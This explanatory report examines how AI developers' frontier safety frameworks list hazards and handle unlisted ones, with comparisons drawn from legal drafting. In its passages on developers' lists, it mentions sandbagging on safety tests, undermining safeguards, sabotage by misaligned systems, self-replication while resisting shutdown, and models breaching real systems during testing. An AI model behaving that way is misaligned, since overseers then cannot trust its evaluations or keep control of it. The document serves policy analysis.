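# Catch-all clauses for unforeseen uses in AI risk frameworks

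## What a list of hazards leaves undecided

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and limiting those risks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea, and Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

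Most of the frameworks work in the same way. The developer starts from a hazard, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and describes a plausible path from the model to the harm. It uses that path to set a capability threshold, which describes the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. For biological weapons, that might be the ability to give real help to someone with only basic scientific training. The developer then tests new models against the threshold. If a model comes close, the developer has to guard its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) more tightly, restrict what users can get out of it, or hold back the release until those protections are ready. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, calls this an "if-then" structure.

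Each of those steps needs a named hazard. A laboratory can test whether a model helps a novice grow a virus, but nobody can write a test for "anything else that might go badly". The Forum also points to resources, since developers reserve this extra scrutiny for a few extreme risks and leave the rest to their ordinary risk policies. The lists are therefore short. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research appear most often in METR's comparison. Meta's list covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also includes harmful manipulation and misalignment. A policy or law whose duties attach to a written list is an enumerated framework. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the developers' documents as tools for "specified risks".

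*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five developers' frameworks with the older international standards that engineers use for medical devices and other products. Those standards require an organisation to find and describe whatever risks are "reasonably foreseeable", rather than giving it a fixed set.

Hazards outside a framework's list used to be mostly the company's own business, but that has begun to change. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation in California, although what counts as a violation is still legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier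 Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five large developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. How well any of this works is uncertain even for listed hazards, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on real-world effectiveness as limited.

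### Three default rules

If someone finds a dangerous use for a model that no listed category covers, the developer can amend the list. Developers revise their frameworks often, and METR's *Published company policies* indexes nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023. Legislators extend lists too. In November 2026 US Representative Lori Trahan updated her FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, to add a category for catastrophic risk from AI that trains its own successors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). But an amendment comes after someone has noticed the problem. Until then a default rule applies, which is whatever the framework provides, explicitly or by silence, for uses outside the listed categories. There are three possible default rules.

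A framework can treat any use missing from its list of hazards as allowed, just as criminal law allows acts that no statute prohibits. When the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron broke, a federal statute made it a crime to persuade another person to shred documents, but it did not punish people who shredded the documents themselves. Congress closed the gap in 2002, but only for future acts. Chief Justice John Roberts recounted the episode in the Supreme Court's *Fischer v. United States* (2024).

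**Forbidden by default.** A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it, and the company must make the case for approval.

Some decisions can be left to someone's judgement. The US Transportation Security Administration, for example, publishes a long list of what passengers may take on to an aircraft but leaves the final decision to the officer at the checkpoint.

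A framework that only lists hazards allows any unlisted case by default, because no threshold exists to trigger a test or safeguard. Forbidding everything unlisted would suit a medicine, which has a few intended uses, much better than a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can count. The practical alternative is judgement, which raises the questions of who decides and what triggers a decision. In the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" are common even for steps as large as pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision.

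Drafters can change the default with a catch-all clause, which describes cases outside the list in general terms and extends duties to them.

### Unlisted, unforeseen and unforeseeable

A hazard is *unlisted* if it is not on the list, *unforeseen* if the list's drafters did not think of it, and *unforeseeable* if no reasonable effort at the time would have uncovered it. Drafters leave out many hazards they know about, so an unlisted hazard may be familiar to them. For example, Amazon's list omits harmful manipulation, which is on Google DeepMind's published list.

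A hypothetical city ordinance from 1930 shows why the difference matters. It bans two poisonous coolants from household refrigerators, ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and adds a catch-all for "any other danger to the household that the maker knows of".

- *Unlisted:* methyl chloride was a third coolant in common use. Leaks had killed people in Chicago in the late 1920s, and makers knew it. The clause applies.
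- *Unforeseen:* refrigerator doors latched from the outside, and over the following decades children climbed into discarded refrigerators and suffocated. A maker who had never considered the point did not "know of" the danger, so the clause does nothing, though an hour spent thinking about latches and children would have been enough to find it. Congress required doors that open from the inside in 1956.
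- *Unforeseeable:* the industry replaced the poisonous gases with chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed wonderfully safe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. No test open to a maker in 1930 would have revealed it.

A stricter ordinance could have required makers to look for dangers as well as act on known ones. They would then have found the danger of the latch, but not the harm to the ozone layer. Broad wording in a clause therefore matters less than it seems to, because someone has to search for a case and recognise it before the clause can apply.

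Stelling and colleagues looked for commitments by AI developers to find risk domains that nobody had yet identified, and all twelve companies scored between 0 and 10 per cent. The scores cover published documents, so a company with a good private process would still score badly, and several frameworks have changed since. But in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from the wider literature that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Part of the difficulty is technical. What a model can do depends on how a user prompts it and which tools a customer connects to it, so the developer has to foresee uses without ever seeing everything the model can do.

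It is also hard to judge afterwards whether an unforeseen hazard could have been foreseen. Once children have died, the danger looks obvious, so an investigator has to reconstruct what a careful person would have asked before anyone knew the latch was dangerous.

### Two meanings of "residual"

In risk management, residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. For example, a developer who finds that a model could help with cyberattacks might add filters and monitoring, then ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The hazard in this case was on the list from the start. The Frontier Model Forum uses "residual" in this sense when it writes of "residual risk thresholds" for deployment.

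Lawyers use "residual" differently. The Supreme Court calls a clause residual when it covers conduct that the specific items before it do not mention. The two senses can differ completely. A hazard that no one has listed has no safeguards of its own, so all of its risk remains, but no calculation of residual risk will include it. *Unlisted risk* is the clearer name for a risk that is not on the list. In *residual-risk language*, meaning the passages in developers' policies that deal with such risks, "residual" has the lawyers' sense.

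### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, because the legislature decides in advance how fast is too fast. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, which leaves that decision to the driver at the time and to a judge later. The standard can account for an icy night, when 65 is too fast, but it is harder to follow because drivers can't be certain what it requires. Economists have tried to model this loss of certainty. From the end of 1995, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and instead required drivers to be "reasonable and prudent". In 1998 the state's supreme court struck the requirement down as too vague, in the case of a man whom an officer had stopped at 85. In AI risk frameworks, a list of hazards with capability thresholds is close to a rule, and a catch-all clause is usually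 a standard added to it.

### How courts read a list

General words are hard to apply even without a list. In 1958 the philosopher of law H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes count. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where a judge has to decide what the rule ought to cover because the word alone does not settle it. In a reply the same year, Lon Fuller doubted that even the core was settled. He asked whether the rule would keep out a working army truck that veterans wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial.

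A drafter who wants to avoid the penumbra can write a list instead. Say the park forbids "cars, motorcycles and lorries". Under *expressio unius*, a canon or rule of thumb that courts use, naming some things implies excluding others. Bicycles may therefore enter, but by the same logic tanks may too. The canon assumes that the drafter chose to leave out whatever is not on the list. In *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002), a disability law let employers turn away a worker who would endanger other people but did not mention a worker who would endanger only himself. The Supreme Court declined to treat the omission as an exclusion, partly because Congress had written that job requirements "may include" not endangering others, which suggests an example rather than a complete list. For an unforeseen hazard, the canon's assumption is false, because drafters cannot choose to omit something they have not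 thought of.

Suppose the park instead forbids "cars, motorcycles, lorries or other vehicles". Under a second canon, *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), courts read general words after a list in light of the list. The named vehicles all have engines, so the bicycle is probably still allowed, while an electric scooter could be argued either way. Roberts gave an everyday example in *Fischer*. A zoo tells visitors not to pet, feed, yell at or throw things at the animals, "or otherwise disturb them". A visitor who eats lunch in front of a hungry gorilla may well disturb it, but has not broken the rule, because all the named acts involve direct interaction with the animals.

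The case concerned a law that Congress passed after Enron. It punishes anyone who corruptly destroys or conceals records to keep them out of an official proceeding, or who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" one. Prosecutors used the second part against Joseph Fischer, who had entered the Capitol on January 6, 2021. A federal appeals court held that "otherwise" covered every other form of corrupt obstruction. Six of the nine justices disagreed and limited the second part to interference with evidence and other things used in the proceeding. Roberts argued that under the wider reading, the specific examples would have been redundant, and activists and lobbyists could have faced decades in prison.

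The Supreme Court also recalled a firearms law whose general wording had a worse outcome. The law imposed a fifteen-year minimum sentence on some offenders with earlier convictions for burglary, arson, extortion, crimes with explosives, or conduct that "otherwise" carried a serious risk of injury. In 2008 the justices held that drunk driving, though dangerous, was too unlike the named crimes to count. In 2015 they held the general phrase void for vagueness.

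In a policy that covers "biological weapons, cyberattacks and other severe risks", the last four words may cover less than they seem to. A court that applied *ejusdem generis* would first ask what the named items have in common. It could decide that they are weapons, that they involve a malicious user, or that they can do damage on a huge scale. Large-scale manipulation of voters involves a malicious user and might do damage on that scale, but it is not a weapon. *The Association Game* (Ziemnick 2025) discusses this difficulty of finding a common theme, along with some scholars' complaint that judges can use the choice to bring in their own policy preferences. For now, most frameworks have a friendlier reader than a court, because the company that wrote the text also interprets it. Under laws that punish a developer for breaking its own framework, outsiders will interpret the text.

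Three kinds of clause are meant to cover hazards that a list omits: residual-risk language in developers' own policies, end-use catch-alls in export controls, and general-duty clauses in safety law. An end-use catch-all requires a licence for an unlisted item when it is destined for a named prohibited use or user. A general-duty clause requires an employer, for instance, to protect workers from serious hazards, including those that no specific standard covers. These clauses can be compared on coverage and predictability. *Coverage* is the share of seriously harmful cases in which a clause requires someone to act. *Predictability* is how well a regulated party can tell in advance what the clause requires. Montana's speed law had broad coverage but failed on predictability.

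## How developers choose the hazards on their lists

How much a catch-all clause has to cover depends on which hazards the developer's list leaves out, and developers use different criteria to decide what to list. OpenAI lists a hazard only if it passes a published test. Google works backward from the harms it can foresee, and Anthropic names a few risks that it treats as its highest priorities.

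### OpenAI's five criteria

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is writing a third version because its models are reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 assessment of a new model, still uses the 2025 wording.

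That version has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests its major new models in each category and prepares safeguards in advance. A capability qualifies if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI based these five criteria partly on Meta's framework.

Including a hazard on this list can halt a model's development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of the two levels in its framework. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development at that level until it has specified good enough safeguards. According to Axios, the company paused training for two weeks and kept its largest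 planned training run on hold.

A risk is *plausible* if someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. This requirement keeps vague fears off the list, but it also excludes every unforeseen hazard and some that people have foreseen. For example, OpenAI does not track the danger that a model might copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown, because the threat models for this danger (accounts of who or what would cause the harm, and how) are not yet mature enough.

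The second criterion, that a risk be *measurable*, probably excludes the most hazards. OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track" the potential for severe harm. Its tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions about how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. Abilities related to nuclear weapons are harder to test. Although few harms are more severe than a nuclear explosion, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks off the tracked list in 2025 and into a category for further research. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and also pointed to physical barriers such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. Its models should still refuse to help build such weapons.

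Developers are also less likely to list harms that depend on how many people use a model, because these are hard to measure before release. A laboratory can test whether a model writes a persuasive essay, but not what happens to a country when half the population asks the same model for political advice for five years. Any harm there would depend on the users and their institutions as much as on the model, and the evidence would appear only after the developer had decided to release the model.

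There is still a good argument for the measurability criterion. A threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. If a company promises to stop at a level that nobody can measure, outsiders can't check whether it kept the promise, and its own staff will argue before every release about whether the model has reached that level. Measurable thresholds therefore make a framework more predictable, in the sense used in the last section.

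OpenAI treats the lack of a good test for a hazard as a reason to leave it off the list. This criterion reflects the state of testing, which may have little to do with the size of the danger. It also makes the company less cautious about uncertainty outside the list than within it. When tests of a listed hazard were inconclusive, as with Astra, OpenAI assumed the worst.

OpenAI does not apply the measurability criterion very strictly either. A model reaches the lower threshold for self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. That is a sensible concern, but the threshold is not precise. The company seems to tolerate more imprecision for some hazards than for others.

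OpenAI defines a *severe* harm as one that causes thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. If a model helped criminals steal $2,000 from each of a million people, the $2 billion loss would be about one per cent of the smallest sum that could count. Harms that people don't normally measure in deaths or dollars, such as a stolen election, are also hard to fit into the definition. OpenAI set the bar high so that the worst risks get the most attention, and it handles lesser harms through its other safety measures.

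A harm is *net new* only if people could not have caused it with the tools available around 2021 and no frontier AI. The early date keeps the baseline from rising as each generation of models makes more harms possible. A harm can be new because of its scale, what it costs to carry out, or who can cause it. For example, expert laboratories could grow dangerous viruses long before 2021 but novices could not, so a model that enables novices to do so creates a new risk. The criterion excludes cases where AI makes a familiar harm somewhat more common. Whether a harm counts as new depends heavily on how it is described, however. Fraud in general would not count, but fraud against a million people by one person with a small budget might.

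Finally, the harm has to be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that either people feel it at once or no feasible remedy could prevent it after the triggering event. This excludes slow harms that society would have time to correct. The chlorofluorocarbons in the refrigerator example might well have failed this test, since they damaged the ozone layer over decades and governments were able to agree to phase them out. The criterion relies on people noticing a slow harm and acting on it, and in that case they did so only after two chemists happened to look into the gases' effects.

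Each of the five criteria is reasonable alone, but requiring all five is demanding. If each wrongly excluded a tenth of the truly dangerous hazards, independently of the others, only about 59 per cent (0.9⁵) would pass all five. In practice, a hazard that fails one criterion often fails another, so the same error rate would exclude fewer hazards. A catch-all clause that reused the five criteria would still exclude most of the dangerous hazards missing from the list.

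### Working back from the harm

Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, first identify the "main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm. They then work out the minimal set of abilities a model would need to take each path. That set becomes a "Critical Capability Level", Google's name for a capability threshold. In one path, for example, a group with modest resources seeks a biological weapon. A model reaches the corresponding level when it helps such groups enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1 also introduced some lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

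Google can list a hazard before a mature test for it exists. It lists harmful manipulation even though it calls the research "nascent" and its own threshold exploratory. Its list can therefore include hazards that would not meet OpenAI's criteria.

Google's framework covers only the "main" and "foreseeable" paths to harm. The word "main" lets Google leave out paths that it knows about and considers minor. The word "foreseeable" leaves out paths that no reasonable effort would reveal, which is reasonable. But anyone could foresee some paths that nobody has traced, as with the refrigerator latches that trapped children inside. Google can set a capability level only for a path that its staff have identified, so in practice the framework leaves out these paths too.

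### Anthropic's table of thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, contains a table with four rows:

- AI systems that help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- systems that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, where they could commit sabotage
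- systems that automate research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security.

For each row, Anthropic lists its own plans and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of OpenAI's five criteria. Anthropic wants it to cover the catastrophic risks "we prioritize most", and by catastrophic it means things like existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The company must explain how it chose its threat models in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. Those reports make the choice easier to examine, although *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that they still rely largely on the company's own account.

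Anthropic also considers ease of measurement, but at a later stage, when it decides what to test. Its row on automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company tests only for AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. One version of the test is whether AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It still kept the hazard on the list. This makes the framework somewhat less predictable, since nobody can be sure in advance when a model will cross the threshold, but it requires the company to keep assessing the hazard.

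The most surprising omission is cyberattacks, which have no row even though Axios reports that Anthropic found evidence that its models had breached real-world systems during testing. Anthropic's very high bar for a catastrophe may explain the gap, since most cyberattacks, even expensive ones, would not destabilise the world. Anthropic deals with other risks through its usage policy and other work, so a risk without a row may still have safeguards.

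### The lists compared

The table shows what each company lists in its main framework. The Meta column is based on METR's December 2025 comparison, and the Amazon column on the framework Amazon published in February 2025.

| Hazard | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (April 2026) | Amazon (February 2025) | Meta (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
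| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misaligned AI | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Only chemical and biological weapons appear in every column. A company may still work on a hazard marked "no". OpenAI, for example, studies several forms of misalignment without tracking them and requires safeguards against a misaligned model in some cases. Even so, differences in what the models can do are unlikely to explain such different lists, because these companies build broadly similar general-purpose models.

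### When no threshold applies

If a Google model completes all its tests without reaching any of the listed levels, Google deems it to pose "an acceptable level of risk for further development and deployment". Google says this is because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe risk scenarios.

That reason works for the scenarios behind the list. If Google has traced paths A, B and C, and a model lacks some necessary ability for each, it can't take any of them. But it might still be able to take path D, which nobody has traced. The conclusion that the model poses no severe risk follows only if A, B and C are the only paths, or if any model that could take D would also have reached the level for one of the others.

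The rule doesn't mention D, so a model with a dangerous unlisted ability gets the same result as a harmless one. Google's framework, for example, had no threshold for manipulation until September 2025. Under the present rule, an exceptionally manipulative model that reached none of the listed thresholds would have been acceptable in August of that year. A month later, the same model would have needed a closer assessment, only because the list had changed.

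The best defence of a rule that fixes when the assessment is complete is that testing has to stop at some point. No laboratory can show that a general-purpose model is safe in every possible use, and a company that waited for such proof would never release anything. With a fixed rule, engineers and outsiders can tell clearly when the assessment is complete. Google also reviews the framework at least once a year and has other safety practices for other risks, so "acceptable" may mean only that this document gives no reason to stop.

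A defender of the rule can add that abilities tend to improve together. A model capable of some unlisted catastrophe would need to plan, reason and use tools very well, and would probably have reached a listed threshold in biology or cybersecurity first. If so, reaching a listed threshold would be an early sign of unlisted dangers too. This is the strongest argument for the rule, and it may well hold for many hazards. Crossing a threshold would prompt closer scrutiny and better protection of the model's weights, which helps whatever the danger is. But the restrictions on use might not fit the unlisted hazard, because Google designs them for the capability that crossed the threshold. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens, for example, does nothing to stop a financial attack.

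So the defence justifies having a stopping point, but not everything Google infers from it. Google could still release the model while saying only that it had found no severe risk on the paths it examined, which would leave the question about path D open. The framework describes the capability levels as only "one important component" of deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but it gives no other component for a model below all of them.

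### Persuasion leaves one list and joins another

Persuasion shows how a hazard can be added to these lists and later removed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, tracked it alongside cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In August 2024 the company rated its GPT-4o model "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other three categories. Later that year it compared arguments by its o1 model with those of people on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Such a test measures skill at argument, but it is much less clear whether the results closely track the damage from a real propaganda campaign.

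In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of hazards in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead address it through restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, rules for how its models behave, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI explained in the framework that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It cited its definition of severe harm but did not go through the five criteria one by one. Persuasion would also have been hard to fit to the last criterion, since opinions usually change slowly and other people can respond. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas, and he began with persuasion.

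The move had some merit, because an influence campaign leaves traces in how a group of accounts behaves, and investigators may catch it more easily after release than testers could beforehand. But OpenAI's framework no longer set a level of persuasive ability at which the company had to hold a model back, and monitoring can't replace that limit.

Five months later Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework. The current threshold covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google accepts that this kind of harm is slower than others and that society has defences against it, and treats both facts as reasons to avoid very costly security measures. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, the same slowness counts against listing the hazard at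 all.

In May 2026 manipulation appeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, though not in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) published the new document to explain how it complies with California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers the four risks that the European code names: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The entry on manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, much of what the company had taken off its own list a year earlier.

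The law led OpenAI to list manipulation, but OpenAI still decided how to handle it. The other three categories each have a table of risk tiers describing what a model can do at each level, while manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, which is close to what it said in 2025. OpenAI also says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and that framework still doesn't include persuasion. As a result, neither of the company's two lists has a threshold that a model would reach by being highly manipulative.

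OpenAI made the 2025 change by redefining what belonged on its list, and nothing in its explanation suggests that models had become less persuasive. It didn't need permission from anyone outside the company. An internal safety group reviews and approves the threat models for OpenAI's tracked hazards, and the company's leaders have the final say on the group's recommendations. Google's corporate governance bodies review changes to its framework. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to help oversee it.

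## What developers' policies say about risks outside the list

Until a developer updates its list of risks, its response to an unlisted hazard depends on what its policy says about such hazards. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have clauses covering them. Most of these clauses are a sentence or two long, and it is easy to read too much into them.

One way to test whether such a sentence creates a duty is to try to describe a breach. If a company promises a report every six months and seven months pass without one, it has clearly broken the promise. But if a company writes that it may pause development when it sees fit, nothing it does could breach that sentence, because the sentence only preserves a power the company already had.

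Suppose a tester notices by accident that a new model could crash a stock market using only legal trades. None of the three companies lists this hazard, and it is not a cyberattack, because the model doesn't break into anything. Six types of wording in their policies might still cover it.

| Type of wording | What triggers it | What the company must do | Who decides | Who outside can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
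| Promise to search (OpenAI 2023, Google 2026) | Nothing, since the search is continuous | Look for new kinds of risk | Company leaders or governance bodies | Nobody directly |
| Waiting list (OpenAI 2025) | OpenAI thinks a known hazard serious but not ready to track | Study it and review the findings | Company leaders, on an internal group's advice | Readers of any summaries OpenAI publishes |
| Minimum list (Anthropic 2026) | The calendar | Assess the listed threats and explain the choice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Readers of the public report, and sometimes an outside reviewer |
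| Open definition (OpenAI 2026) | A foreseeable and material risk of severe harm | Assess and reduce it, in practice within four categories | Company leaders | Regulators, and readers of published model documents |
| Reserved freedom (Anthropic 2026) | The company's own judgement | Nothing definite | The company | Nobody |
| Disclaimer (Anthropic 2026) | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody | Nobody |

The promise to search, the waiting list and the minimum list create duties, but most are loose. The open definition creates a duty that is broad as written but much narrower in practice. The approaches in the last two rows create no duty that an outsider could enforce.

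### Promises to search

OpenAI went furthest. In its 2023 framework, it called its list of four hazards "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a process to look for "unknown unknowns", kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. Aleksander Madry, who led the company's Preparedness team, described them in a statement to the US Senate as risks "we might not yet realize we should be tracking".

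OpenAI's Preparedness team had to watch for new kinds of risk, using outside research and the misuse the company saw among its users. If the team found one, it had to propose adding it to the framework, with draft wording and the evidence for and against. The team reported every month to an internal safety group, the company's leaders and the board. The safety group weighed the proposal and the leaders decided, but the board could overrule them. The team could also ask for a faster process if a severe risk was developing quickly.

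The tester would therefore have had a way to report the discovery, and the board would probably have read about it within a month or so. It is less clear whether the discovery could have held up a release. OpenAI allowed a release only if the model scored "medium" or lower on a scorecard after safeguards. The sample scorecard had a row for unknown unknowns, which rated the risk "low" both before and after safeguards. But OpenAI defined those levels and gave example tests only for the four listed hazards. A rating for unidentified risks also doesn't mean much, because nobody can test for them or show that a safeguard has reduced them.

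Google promises only to "continue to assess" whether severe risks may arise in other domains and to update its approach "as appropriate". It draws on its own catalogues of risks, its staff's expertise and outside research. The framework doesn't assign the work to a particular team or set a deadline, apart from the yearly review of the whole document. Google would break the promise only if it stopped assessing altogether, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

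Google aims to tell governments about models that have both reached one of its Critical Capability Levels and pose an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A model that could crash markets might not have reached any of these levels. Google could still choose to tell someone about it, but its stated aim would not apply.

### What happened to the unknown unknowns

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework does not include the search for unknown unknowns. Its change log has twelve entries, including one on giving safety drills a lower priority, but none mentions the search's removal.

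OpenAI still has the fast track, still reviews its tracked hazards periodically or when it learns "significant new information", and still reviews the whole framework at least once a year. But it no longer gives a team the job of looking for new kinds of risk and arguing for their inclusion, and it no longer promises a monthly report. It has also dropped the admission that the list is incomplete. The new introduction says instead that a "limited number" of capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm. These changes reduce coverage, at least in the written policy, because a company can review its list every year without searching for anything new.

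OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 doesn't restore the search for unknown hazards. It refers to "structured processes" for identifying systemic risks, but its account of them closely follows the company's 2025 description of how it chooses which risks to track. The processes draw on internal research and, "where appropriate", on feedback from outside experts. Someone who already suspected a hazard could raise it through these processes, but the framework doesn't require anyone to look for one.

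It is also uncertain who would look for risks outside the list. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains. OpenAI is now writing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, which could still restore the search for such risks.

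Some critics of OpenAI were glad to see the section removed. The ailabwatch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the idea "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". The post gave no evidence that OpenAI ignored it, and this is hard to check because the monthly reports were internal. There is a little evidence against the claim. The 2025 version includes two hazards that had no entries of their own in 2023: "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use, and the undermining of safeguards. Somebody at OpenAI was evidently considering risks outside the old list, though the formal process may not have been the reason.

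### A waiting list for known hazards

Those two hazards are among OpenAI's five Research Categories, which the company introduced in 2025. The others are nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction), and autonomous replication (a model copying itself and acquiring resources). OpenAI believes all five could contribute to severe harm but "do not yet meet our criteria" for tracking.

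For each Research Category, OpenAI promises to work on the threat model and on better ways to measure the capability, and to share summaries of its findings "where feasible". The internal safety group receives periodic reviews and considers whether to recommend a change. A year without any work on a category would break these commitments, but no Research Category has a threshold at which OpenAI must stop a release. The framework lists only a "potential response" to each. For sandbagging, OpenAI might assume that the model is as capable as a cautious estimate allows. For autonomous replication, it might start tracking the category.

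A Research Category can also affect how OpenAI treats a listed hazard. A model that has reached the "High" level in cybersecurity is more worrying if it can work for long periods without direction, because it might then carry out an attack by itself. In that case, OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against a misaligned model.

Outsiders learn less about the Research Categories than about the tracked ones. OpenAI promises to publish its capability evaluations for every tracked hazard with each major release, but it makes no such promise for the Research Categories. As ailabwatch pointed out, this leaves out long-range autonomy, which may be the ability that determines whether a model needs safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI also promises to bring in outside testers for tracked capabilities if it thinks a release warrants them, but not for other capabilities.

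A waiting list can hold only hazards that someone has already thought of, so it doesn't cover unforeseen ones. It does keep a hazard under consideration when it is off the main list only because nobody can measure it yet, as with nuclear weapons. But OpenAI chooses what goes on the waiting list. The company could add market manipulation the week after the tester's discovery, or leave it off, as it did with persuasion when it removed that hazard from the main list.

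### A list that is only a minimum

Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover the relevant threat models, which will "at a minimum" include the four in its table of thresholds. Without the words "at a minimum", a reader applying the *expressio unius* canon might infer that Anthropic meant to leave out every other threat. The words "may include" prevented a similar inference in *Echazabal*.

The phrase allows a report to cover other threats but doesn't require it, so a report that covered only the four listed threats could still comply. The surrounding requirements are stronger. Anthropic must publish its criteria for choosing which threats to assess, give its view of the overall level of risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If a report left out the danger to stock markets, a reader who knew about it could check the omission against the published criteria. A duty to explain the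 choice of threats is weaker than a duty to search for others, but outsiders can see whether Anthropic has met it.

The duty is weaker for models that only Anthropic's staff use. Before releasing such a model, Anthropic has to include it in a Risk Report only if it could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. If the model's only unusual danger was to stock markets, Anthropic could leave it out until release, even though a malicious employee or anyone who stole its weights could use it before then.

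An unlisted hazard also can't by itself trigger a mandatory external review. Anthropic must get a full external review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Since April 2026, however, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review of any report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers comment on the report's reasoning and recommend ways to reduce risk, so a reviewer who thought Anthropic had missed a hazard could say so publicly.

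### An open definition

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has the broadest wording of the six. It defines systemic risk to include "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" from OpenAI's most advanced models. These include the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of losses, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is far higher.

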